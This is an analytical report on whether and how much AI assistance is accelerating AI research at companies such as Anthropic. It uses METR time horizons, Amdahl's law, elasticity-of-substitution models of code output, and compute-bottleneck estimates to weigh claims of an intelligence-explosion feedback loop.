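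These factors measure how much faster the code runs, and research as a whole speeds up far less. They are also larger when the starting code is inefficient. Anthropic doesn't say how far a researcher would get in a week. The test does show that Claude has become extremely good at a task with a fixed goal and a quick, exact score, and some parts of AI research resemble that task.

The second test measures whether Claude can choose the next step in a research session. Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher took a detour that turned out badly. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's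 64% of the time.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so a score of 51% does not mean that Opus 4.5's judgment was as good as theirs. Models would presumably win less often at moments picked at random. With 129 cases, each percentage is also uncertain by about 8 or 9 points either way, and a Claude judge may favour suggestions that resemble its own. Anthropic uses the researchers' choices only as a baseline for comparing models, and regards the rise in scores as an early signal.

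Anthropic has also let agents run a whole project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the stronger model could do. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, working for 800 hours in total and using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic deploys.

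### Does a shorter doubling time show AI speeding up AI?

If AI were speeding up AI research, models should improve faster, and their time horizons might double in less time. Doubling times have shortened, but this could have other causes. Anthropic says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development.

AI was probably not the main cause when time horizons first began to grow faster. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts their doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025. The drop from 210 days to 135 means growth became about 1.56 times as fast. Yet Dario Amodei later estimated that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by only about 5% in mid-2025. Even if the true figure was several times higher, AI assistance could explain only part of the change.

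Companies were also training larger models and using much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, as it can in METR's tests. METR points out that anything a computer can score can also become training material. Reinforcement learning could therefore have raised time horizons more than general research ability.

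*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of computing. In November 2026, horizons were still growing about tenfold a year. The doubling time alone doesn't show whether the gains from reinforcement learning had yet to slow or AI assistance had begun to make up for a slowdown.

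Horizons could also grow faster without any change in the pace of research. An AI that could do everything people can do would have an unlimited horizon, so at some point each doubling should become easier than the last. If one doubling takes seven months and each later one needs 10% less progress than the one before, then at a constant pace of research the next six would take 6.3, 5.7, 5.1, 4.6, 4.1 and 3.7 months. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more basic objection that measures of AI ability, unlike temperature, don't have units of equal size, so a faster-rising line need not mean faster improvement.

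The shape of the trend in time horizons is uncertain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's results and found that they matched past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

A steady doubling time would not show that AI contributes nothing, either. If progress gets harder as the easy ideas run out, the doubling time might lengthen from four months to five without AI's help. AI that made progress 25% faster would keep it at four.

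By late 2026, AI assistance was a more plausible cause of faster progress than it had been in 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of a recent acceleration there to AI, based on internal evidence that Anthropic mostly redacted. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks some of the recent speedup still came from reinforcement learning making progress easier. Davidson adds that anyone who doubts AI's contribution has to believe that research effort now yields more progress than before, which would also make a future feedback loop stronger.

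## From faster coding to more research

A tool that speeds up coding can't save more hours than coding used to take. Amdahl's law expresses this as a formula. If coding took a share a of all working time before AI, and AI makes it u times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of:

1 / (1 − a + a/u)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 30 of them for coding, and AI speeds up nothing else.

| Coding speedup | Hours of coding | Other hours | Total hours | Speedup of the whole project |
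|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 2 times | 15 | 70 | 85 | 1.18 |
| 4 times | 7.5 | 70 | 77.5 | 1.29 |
| 10 times | 3 | 70 | 73 | 1.37 |
| Infinitely fast | 0 | 70 | 70 | 1.43 |

If coding takes 30 of a project's 100 hours, a tool that wrote code instantly would make the project only 1.43 times as fast. A tool that made coding ten times faster would already save 27 of those 30 hours. Making it instant would save only three more, while making the other 70 hours of work a tenth faster would save more than six.

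The most that faster coding alone can speed up research depends on how much of the researcher's time went to coding. The limit is 2x if coding took half the time and 5x if it took 80%. A researcher can exceed this limit if AI also helps with other work, such as by slightly improving experiment plans.

### Review as a bottleneck

The formula assumes that the other 70 hours stay the same, but faster coding can add to them because someone has to check the extra code. If an engineer adds 100 lines a day and a colleague reviews 400 lines an hour, the review takes 15 minutes a day. If the engineer starts adding eight times as many lines, it takes two hours.

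Anthropic cites Amdahl's law to explain why human review became a bottleneck there. *Anthropic Technical Expert* (Richmond, 2026) quotes Fiona Fung, who manages the Claude Code team, as saying "Coding is no longer the bottleneck." According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, Fung named verification, code review and security as the steps that now slow the team down. She also warned that the automated systems that build and test each change can struggle to keep up.

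Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed code change before anyone can merge it. The company tested this on past changes and found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of those bugs. But a company that dropped human review would be relying on a reviewer that misses many serious bugs.

Outside engineering, too, Anthropic's staff came up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue. Faster coding doesn't reduce the time it takes to choose between them.

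O'Reilly's article also cites an analysis by CircleCI, a company whose service automatically tests code changes. Across 28 million test runs at thousands of software teams, activity rose 59%. But for the median team, activity fell 7% on the main branch, the version of the code that a team releases. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. A few very active teams could account for much of the 59% rise, and the analysis doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Still, the results fit the pattern of teams starting more work without finishing more.

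### Work that was not worth doing before

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, but people choose different tasks when some become faster. METR illustrates this with an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The engineer still splits the day evenly and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

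The old list of tasks would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a speed uplift of 1.33. The new list takes eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, a speed uplift of 1.5. The value uplift lies between the two. If a day's value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, it rises from 4 to 5.66, a factor of 1.41. In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, and the gap between the measures widens.

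| Measure | Pull requests 2 times faster | Pull requests 5 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Speed uplift on the old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Value uplift | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Speed uplift on the new tasks | 1.50 | 3.00 |

The measures keep this order as long as people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time to produce the most value. The order may not hold if they misjudge the speedup, or if they spend time now learning a tool that will help them later.

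Estimates of time saved on today's work usually belong in the bottom row, so METR (2026) treated its estimates of staff time savings as a soft upper limit. Substitution may also be why respondents to METR's survey reported larger gains in speed than in value. METR's trials are harder to place because developers submitted tasks knowing they would have AI for only some of them. METR thinks their lists may therefore have fallen somewhere between the old tasks and the new.

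The economist Tom Cunningham coined the term "Cadillac task" for something a person does only because AI has made it easy, and which adds much less value than the time saved would suggest. METR reports that its own staff have diagrammed how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and have redone a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check.

Such work is rarely worthless. If a task takes 25 hours by hand and one hour with AI, someone who chooses to do it with AI presumably thinks it is worth at least one hour of other work. The task is then worth at least 4% as much as 25 hours of other work.

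The same reasoning applies to one of Anthropic's most striking examples. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic had not assigned anyone to do it, which suggests that the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. They were presumably worth more than the time the engineer spent supervising Claude. Their value could fall anywhere in that wide range, and companies sometimes overlook valuable work, but it would be a mistake to credit AI with four years of progress.

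Substitution can also be hidden within a category of work. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that Claude raises productivity across the economy by roughly 17%. They based this on findings that people regularly use Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%. METR thinks the estimate is probably too high. Claude may help someone translate a paragraph five times faster without speeding up the translation of a whole legal contract as much, and people use Claude for tasks more like the paragraph.

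### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a July note, Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's original time-horizon study, worked out what this might imply about the value of their work. The note is Kwa's opinion, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

Kwa starts from a production function in which a researcher produces value from two inputs, code and everything else. The elasticity of substitution, s, describes how easily one can replace the other. If AI makes coding u times faster, people produce u^s times as much code per unit of other work. When s is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, as each car needs one engine. When s is high, people can replace other work with more code, for example by running a hundred variants of an experiment instead of thinking hard about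 which one to run.

Suppose that coding took a share a of working time before AI, that AI speeds up nothing else, and that people divide their time to produce the most value. The value uplift, v, is then:

v = (a × u^(s−1) + 1 − a)^(1/(s−1))

If s is 0, the formula becomes Amdahl's law. As s approaches 1, its result approaches u^a, although at exactly 1 the formula would divide by zero.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows u, the speedup per hour of coding. Anthropic published M, the increase in total code, which also depends on how much time people spend coding. By the definition of s, code per unit of other work rises by u^s. Other work itself changes by a factor of v^(1−s), because people move time into or out of it. Multiplying the two gives total code:

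M = u^s × v^(1−s)

Setting M = 8 and a = 0.5 leaves two equations in two unknowns, u and v, for any value of s. For example, if s is 2, the first equation becomes v = (u + 1)/2 and the second becomes u²/v = 8. Together they give u² = 4u + 4, so u is 4.83 and v is 2.91.

| Elasticity, s | Coding speedup, u | Share of time spent coding with AI | Value uplift, v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
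| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The coding speedup varies almost fivefold down the table, but the value uplift hardly changes because two effects cancel. If other work limits research (a low s), people shift their time away from coding, so they could have merged 8 times as much code only with a very large coding speedup, which also frees a lot of time for other work. If code can replace other work (a high s), people spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speedup explains the extra code, but each extra line is worth more.

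The cancellation is a coincidence of the number 8. Near s = 1, raising s by a small amount changes the natural logarithm of v by that amount times:

a × (1 − a) × ((ln M)² / 2 − ln M)

This is zero when ln M is 2, which makes M about 7.4. At 8 it is only 0.02.

Kwa concludes that the amount of code is a better starting point than the coding speedup, because it also reflects how people chose to spend their time. If Anthropic had reported that AI made coding 8 times faster per hour, the value uplift could have been anything from 2.2 to 4.5 over the same range of s.

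### What the estimate depends on

The result is much more sensitive to a, the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets a at 50%, roughly the median of the values people thought reasonable when asked, and says that a fuller analysis should vary it. With s at 1, the uplift is 8^a, which is 2.83 when a is 50%, 2.30 when it is 40% and 1.87 when it is 30%. The uplift falls below 2 if researchers spent less than a third of their time coding before AI.

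The model also assumes that people spend their time well. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions and coding took half the time, code output could at most double, because the other work would limit it. Kwa infers from the eightfold rise that the proportions are not fixed. To produce that rise at an s of 0.3, AI would have to make coding about 114 times faster while researchers spent 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible.

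Someone who is confident that research needs nearly fixed proportions could instead conclude from the same figure that much of the code must be padding or a poor use of time, because people could not have had a good use for 8 times as much. The formula can't settle this disagreement, because it assumes that people use their time well.

AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same result, so some of the increase may be padding. Kwa looked for evidence of this among the ten developers in METR's first trial who had finished tasks both with and without AI. They wrote about 1.83 times as many lines with AI (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). If Anthropic's code is wordier by the same factor, the real increase is 8/1.83, or about 4.4, and the value uplift is about 2.1.

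The trial's developers used models from early 2025, so the factor may be different now, though Kwa doubts that it is much larger. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models don't seem much wordier to Kwa, so wordiness can't explain most of the later rise. Even if the first 2.5-fold increase were all padding, a 3.2-fold increase would remain, and the uplift would be about 1.8. But Kwa concedes that code could become more bloated once researchers no longer have time to read it.

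Nate Rush, who worked with METR on its developer trials, objected that several modest adjustments together undo the conclusion. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, 8 times as much code is only about 2.5 times as much useful code, and the uplift is about 1.6. Rush still finds a twofold uplift for a single researcher plausible, but thinks Kwa changed his mind too much based on one measure.

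Rush's second discount may partly repeat one already in Kwa's model. In that model, extra code becomes less valuable as people produce more of it, which is why 8 times the code yields less than 3 times the value. A further discount is justified only if people write more low-value code than the model predicts. They might do so because directing agents is fun or because managers encourage it. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, but staff can see that the company publicizes the number. People can also misjudge when AI is worth using, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

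AI probably doesn't speed up all code equally either. A throwaway plotting script is easier to hand over to AI than the code that controls a large training run. Kwa tested a version of the model in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more, so that a 27-fold speedup on a script corresponds to only a 3-fold speedup on critical code. The uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7, depending on how much of researchers' coding had been low-stakes. Adding the wordiness factor of 1.83 lowered it to between 1.8 and 2.1. The formula's weights for the two kinds of code don't quite fit Kwa's assumption that, before AI, people divided their time well. Weights that do fit give similar ranges: about 2.4 to 2.8 without the wordiness factor and 1.9 to 2.1 with it.

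Uneven gains across engineers can also lower the estimated uplift. Anthropic attributes the eightfold increase to the "typical engineer", but Kwa points out that the figure compares total code per contributor and doesn't measure the median engineer. Suppose nine engineers out of ten merge twice as much code as before and the tenth merges 62 times as much. The average increase is eightfold, but applying the formula to each engineer separately, with s at 1, gives an average uplift of 2.06 instead of the 2.83 it gives for the average.

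The average also covers everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, including people who don't do research. Salespeople who start coding would usually lower it, while occasional contributors who drop out would raise it. Kwa doubts that either effect is large, but Rush is less sure. Anthropic also sells software, and a new feature in Claude Code can be valuable without helping to develop the next model. If most of the extra code went into products, the eightfold figure would overstate the gain in research even if every line were valuable.

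Other adjustments raise the estimate. The model includes only AI's help with code. If AI also made researchers 1.3 times as fast at reading, planning and analysis, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. After weighing all the adjustments, Kwa arrives at a central estimate of about 2.5. Kwa thinks the true figure could be below 2 only if wordiness, low-value code or poor use of time had a very large effect and AI helped little with the rest of the job.

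This is the value uplift for individual researchers, and it doesn't account for company-wide limits such as computing power. It falls between Greenblatt's 1.55 and the 4 from Anthropic's March poll. Applying Rush's discounts lowers it to almost exactly Greenblatt's figure.

### From 8 times to more than 45

In a securities filing on 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported that average daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) calls this a 45-fold rise in productivity in its headline, but the article repeats Anthropic's warning that the figure measures code volume, not an equal gain in productivity.

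Kwa's note came out before this figure, so the results below are this report's own calculations, not METR's or Anthropic's. They come from putting M = 45 into the same two equations, again assuming that coding took up half of working time before AI.

| Elasticity, s | Coding speedup, u | Share of time spent coding with AI | Value uplift, v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 550 | 4% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 45 | 50% | 6.7 |
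| 2 | 23 | 96% | 12.2 |

The amount of code is no longer enough to determine the uplift. The two effects that cancelled at 8 are far out of balance at 45, and the uplift is about 40 times as sensitive to s near s = 1. The spring figure could be used to argue for an uplift of about 2.8 whatever the elasticity, but the autumn figure can't.

The discounts still lower the uplift, but they would have to be much larger to bring it down to 2. With s at 1, an uplift of 2 corresponds to 4 times as much real code. Reaching that figure meant dividing the reported increase by 2 in the spring, but it means dividing by more than 11 for the third quarter. Rush's discounts divide the third-quarter increase by 3, which leaves an uplift between 3.2 and 4.7 for the same range of s.

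Those discounts may well have grown since the spring, though. An engineer who once added 100 lines a day would now add 4,500, and a colleague reviewing 400 lines an hour would need more than 11 hours to read them. People are therefore unlikely to be reading most of the new code closely, so wordy or pointless code is more likely to get through. As code takes less effort to produce, people also have reason to request more of it for less important tasks.

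The 8 and the 45 may not measure the same thing. Both compare code per engineer per day with 2024. According to TecStudio, Anthropic's filing refers to *When AI builds itself*, the article that gave the figure of 8, which suggests that the company used the same method. But the 8, from spring, counted merged lines, while TecStudio describes the 45 as average daily code production. If that includes scripts and experiments that never reach the shared codebase, part of the rise comes from a change of definition.

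Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also gives two baselines for the eightfold increase, 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another. Code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and then rose in 2025, so including 2025 would raise the baseline and shrink the multiple. This difference is too small to explain a jump from 8 to 45.

Timing explains a little more of the jump. Kwa notes that the 8-fold figure covered only about the first half of the second quarter, and that output was probably above 10 times the old level by the end of June. Even so, code per engineer rose more than 5.6-fold in the third quarter, compared with 2.3-fold in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.4-fold in the second. Better models, more agents working in parallel, looser review and a broader count could each have contributed.

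Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by publishing what share of time its researchers now spend directing and checking code. In the table, that share is 4% when the uplift is 3.7 and 96% when it is 12.2. The company could also measure wordiness by having a model strip unnecessary lines from samples of old and new code and comparing how much is left.

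## From more research labour to faster AI progress

Even a reliable measure of how much more researchers achieve with AI would not show how much faster models improve, because research and training also depend on computing power. Overall AI progress therefore speeds up less than research labour does.

Suppose a team tests ten ideas a week, which keeps all its chips busy. AI then makes every researcher four times as fast at everything, but the team gets no new chips, so it can't run more tests of the same size. The researchers can use the extra time to pick better ideas, catch bugs before a test starts, stop failing tests early and try more ideas on smaller models. They will learn more each week, but probably not four times as much.

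The better methods that researchers find account for only part of the next model's improvement. The rest comes from a larger training run, and an AI company can't buy more chips for that run just because its researchers work faster.

### Greenblatt's model

In the post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates the effect with a simple model, which amounts to two formulas:

research progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45

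overall AI progress = 2/3 × research progress + 1/3

L is the serial labour acceleration, and C is the factor by which experiment compute has grown. Both start at 1, so the results are multiples of the pace without AI. The exponents add to 1, so doubling labour and compute together doubles research progress. Doubling labour alone multiplies it by 1.46, and doubling compute alone by 1.37. The second formula reflects Greenblatt's view that better methods account for about two thirds of overall progress and larger training runs for the other third.

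If labour goes 4 times as fast, as Anthropic's staff poll suggested, and compute stays the same, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Two thirds of 2.15 plus one third gives an overall pace of about 1.75 times the original. With Greenblatt's own estimate of 1.55 for labour, research goes 1.27 times as fast and overall progress about 1.2 times. A year's worth of progress would take about seven months in the first case and ten in the second.

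Two other calculations also give about 1.2. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt estimates that a 1.6-fold speedup in engineering makes overall progress 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gets about 1.2 from a 1.6-fold rise in labour productivity. But Todd's 1.6 comes from Greenblatt, so the agreement adds little evidence.

"Twice as fast" can refer to research progress or to overall progress, which also includes gains from larger training runs. Research progress doubles when research labour goes about 3.5 times as fast. For overall progress to double, research progress has to be 2.5 times as fast, because larger training runs contribute no more than before. That requires research labour to go about 5.3 times as fast. A company whose research labour goes 4 times as fast would have doubled its research progress but not its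 overall progress.

### How much the exponents matter

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents, and considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. They give very different results.

| Labour exponent | Overall progress with labour at 1.55 | Overall progress with labour at 4 | Labour needed to double research progress | Labour needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
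| 0.3 | 1.09 | 1.34 | 10.1 | 21.2 |
| 0.55 | 1.18 | 1.76 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.24 | 2.09 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

If labour really goes 4 times as fast, overall progress could be a third faster or more than twice as fast. The share of progress that comes from better methods matters less. Varying it across Greenblatt's suggested range of 60% to 80% moves the middle result only between 1.69 and 1.91 times.

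The exponents are one person's judgement, but company spending offers a rough check. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that if a company divides its budget well, the exponent on each input equals that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would favour a low exponent on labour. But that cost includes final training runs, which Greenblatt's first formula leaves out, so labour's share of the cost of research alone would be higher.

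### Five times, eight times or forty times

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has a more detailed model of the same process. As Greenblatt understands it, the model would need a labour acceleration of about 8 to double overall progress, which corresponds to a labour exponent of 0.44 in the simple formulas. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is less optimistic than the group's earlier work about how much AI speeds up research before full automation.

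Anthropic's estimate of the uplift needed to double progress is much higher. In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported the uplift of about 4 and estimated that it had raised overall progress by less than a factor of 2. It wrote that doubling progress this way would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", which would be about 40. Anthropic's explanation was that research also needs compute, because researchers have to test promising ideas at scale before relying on them.

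This affects a safety decision, since Anthropic uses a doubling of progress as its threshold for dramatic acceleration. If staff really were 4 times as productive, the company would be most of the way to that threshold by Greenblatt's formulas, but still far below it by Anthropic's estimate.

Greenblatt is very sceptical that doubling AI progress would take a 40-fold labour acceleration. In his formulas, that acceleration makes research 7.6 times as fast and overall progress 5.4 times as fast. He trusts the formula only for labour increases below about 30-fold, so these results are extrapolations, but they would have to be far too high for a 40-fold acceleration to only double progress. To match Anthropic's figure, the formulas would need a labour exponent of about 0.25, or 0.3 if better methods accounted for only half of overall progress. Neither value is absurd, but the system card doesn't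 give the values Anthropic used.

Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic relies on an internal model that gives less worrying results than the public ones. He wants the company to publish it or let outsiders review it privately. He would accept the statement if it meant only that progress might double by the time an informal staff poll gave an answer of 40, because he doubts that the poll measures labour acceleration.

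### Can more labour make up for limited compute?

Greenblatt's first formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between labour and compute. Each extra researcher then helps less than the last, but adding enough of them could speed up research without limit, even on today's chips. If the elasticity is below 1, the available compute limits how fast research can go, however many researchers are added.

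Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out where the ceiling would be. It uses a standard production function in which labour and compute have equal weight:

research progress = (0.5 × C^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ determines the elasticity, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative and L grows without limit, the labour term shrinks to zero and speed approaches a maximum of 0.5^(1/ρ). If ρ is −0.2, for example, research can never go more than 32 times as fast. The table applies the same formula to smaller amounts of labour, with compute fixed.

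| Elasticity | Research progress with 4 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 1.9 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 31.6 | None |

The elasticity makes little difference to the speedups that people report today. With 4 times the labour, research goes 1.6 to 2 times as fast, depending on the row. With 1,000 times the labour, which millions of automated researchers might provide, the results differ by a factor of 16. The dispute over elasticity therefore matters mainly for forecasting what happens after full automation.

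Those who expect a bottleneck say that researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and that chips limit how many they can run. As ideas get harder to find, each new one takes more experiments. Economists' estimates for other industries also suggest a low ceiling on the speed-up. One study of American manufacturing put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7, which would limit AI research to about 6 times its present speed if it held there too.

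Forethought, an organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks these estimates transfer poorly. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while automation could raise research labour by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be 6 times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best researcher rather than its median one.

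Forethought also argues that progress is limited by the number of experiments rather than the amount of compute. When methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can reply that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, which keep growing. Forethought answers that the world's chips can run far fewer such experiments now than ten years ago, yet progress hasn't slowed. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the number of researchers and total compute both grew quickly in those years and may have made up for the shortage of large experiments.

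Forethought's best guess is a ρ between −0.2 and 0, or an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, which would leave plenty of room for acceleration before compute became a hard limit. It chose this range partly because it judges a ceiling below 10 implausible, but it concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. Separately, Forethought interviewed AI researchers for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, and they guessed that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. They stressed how uncertain they were, and the lower end of their range would mean a severe bottleneck.

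Chips may not be the only limit. Epoch AI argues that a company also needs ways to divide work among many researchers, coordinate them and combine their results. Anthropic's teams of AI agents are an early example of this.

### What company data can tell us

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) provides the best direct estimates of the elasticity of substitution between research compute and staff. It examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between the two from 2014 to 2024, while computing got much cheaper relative to wages. If compute became ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company would use the same amount of compute per employee as before with an elasticity of 0, ten times as much with an elasticity of 1, and a hundred times as much with an elasticity of 2.

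The first version of the analysis gave an elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute of 2.58, implying that labour could easily replace compute. The second version counted how many large experiments a company could afford, where a large experiment is one the size of the company's biggest training run. Those runs grew so quickly that each large experiment became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was not statistically different from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

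We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had better data for the first version. But adding the size of training runs to the analysis completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if the first version were correct.

Both versions also rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was constant but not a third, the error would not affect the estimates. If the ratio changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second, because the assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance. The staff counts include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

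Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider the evidence mixed on whether limited compute would hold back progress. They think the answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might improve these predictions, but small experiments may reveal less as models grow. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) acknowledges that limited experiment compute could hold back progress, but its economic model does not include this limit.

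Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier estimates inconclusive. They suggest an experiment in which companies randomly give research teams different amounts of labour and compute. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Could the speedup sustain itself?

AI can speed up research without starting a runaway process. Cunningham and colleagues ask when acceleration would become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep getting faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing.

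They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. A model gains about one point when its training methods become 15% more efficient. They estimate from past growth in methods and research inputs that each 15% gain in efficiency makes the next about 15% harder to find. A one-point improvement in AI must therefore raise research productivity by 15% to maintain the pace of progress, and by more to increase it.

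Cunningham and colleagues then compare this threshold with what has happened so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose by about 9% a point. It would have had to rise about ninefold to meet the threshold. They conclude that the feedback loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seems to be getting stronger.

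The true figure may be more than 9% below the threshold. The 4 comes from Anthropic's poll, which probably overstates the gain, and it measures what people get done, not research progress. Greenblatt's formula converts the 4 to 2.15, which is only about 5% a point.

But the threshold may be too high. It is based on a 2024 estimate that methods become three times as efficient each year, which covers only the first stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the threshold drops to about 7%. The poll's 9% would then be above it, and the 5% would still be below.

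An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity doubled within the last four points, the loop would already have passed the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues see other signs that the loop is strengthening, such as OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

However, some better methods work well only in large training runs. If companies stopped enlarging those runs, methods would contribute less to progress, so Greenblatt's division into two thirds and one third may not hold. But Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected the runs to keep growing, and that they might look for different ones if compute stayed fixed.

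AI agents also seem to run out of good ideas quickly. METR (2026) tried them on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. After spending more than $10,000 on agents, METR estimated that they were better value than people only up to a budget somewhere between $0 and $3,000. The agents found the easy improvements cheaply and then stalled. This result comes from a single run on one task, and newer models may do better.

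Progress could also come in spurts. If AI speeds up only the parts of research that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, those parts improve until the rest of the work limits overall progress.

### How long a speedup lasts

Greenblatt's figures describe the pace at one moment. Researchers tend to find the easier ideas first, so a speedup fades unless research effort keeps growing faster than it used to.

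Chan, Winter and colleagues' average of earlier estimates implies that methods become about twice as hard to improve each time their efficiency doubles. If AI made research 2.15 times as fast and then never improved, the extra speed would shrink as methods became more efficient than they would otherwise have been. It would be almost gone once they were about 2.15 times as efficient. If methods normally triple in efficiency every year, the whole benefit would be a permanent lead of about eight months.

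If AI keeps improving, it can keep adding to research effort. After full automation, the pace of progress depends on whether research effort grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Economists express this as a ratio called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if the ratio is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

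In two of the three areas, however, the 90% interval includes values below 1. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some gains attributed to better methods may have come from more chips. The estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that its forecast depended mainly on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how quickly automation spreads through research tasks.

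## Measuring the pace of progress directly

The estimates discussed so far start with people using AI and work forwards, and each step from faster coding to better models adds uncertainty. Researchers can also measure how fast models improve, look for a change of pace, and then ask how much of the change AI caused. They then don't have to guess how useful a dashboard is or how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, because any help AI gave should show up in the models. But the measure of improvement has to stay comparable for years, and AI companies change many other things while they adopt AI, which makes its effect harder to isolate.

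### How a capability index works

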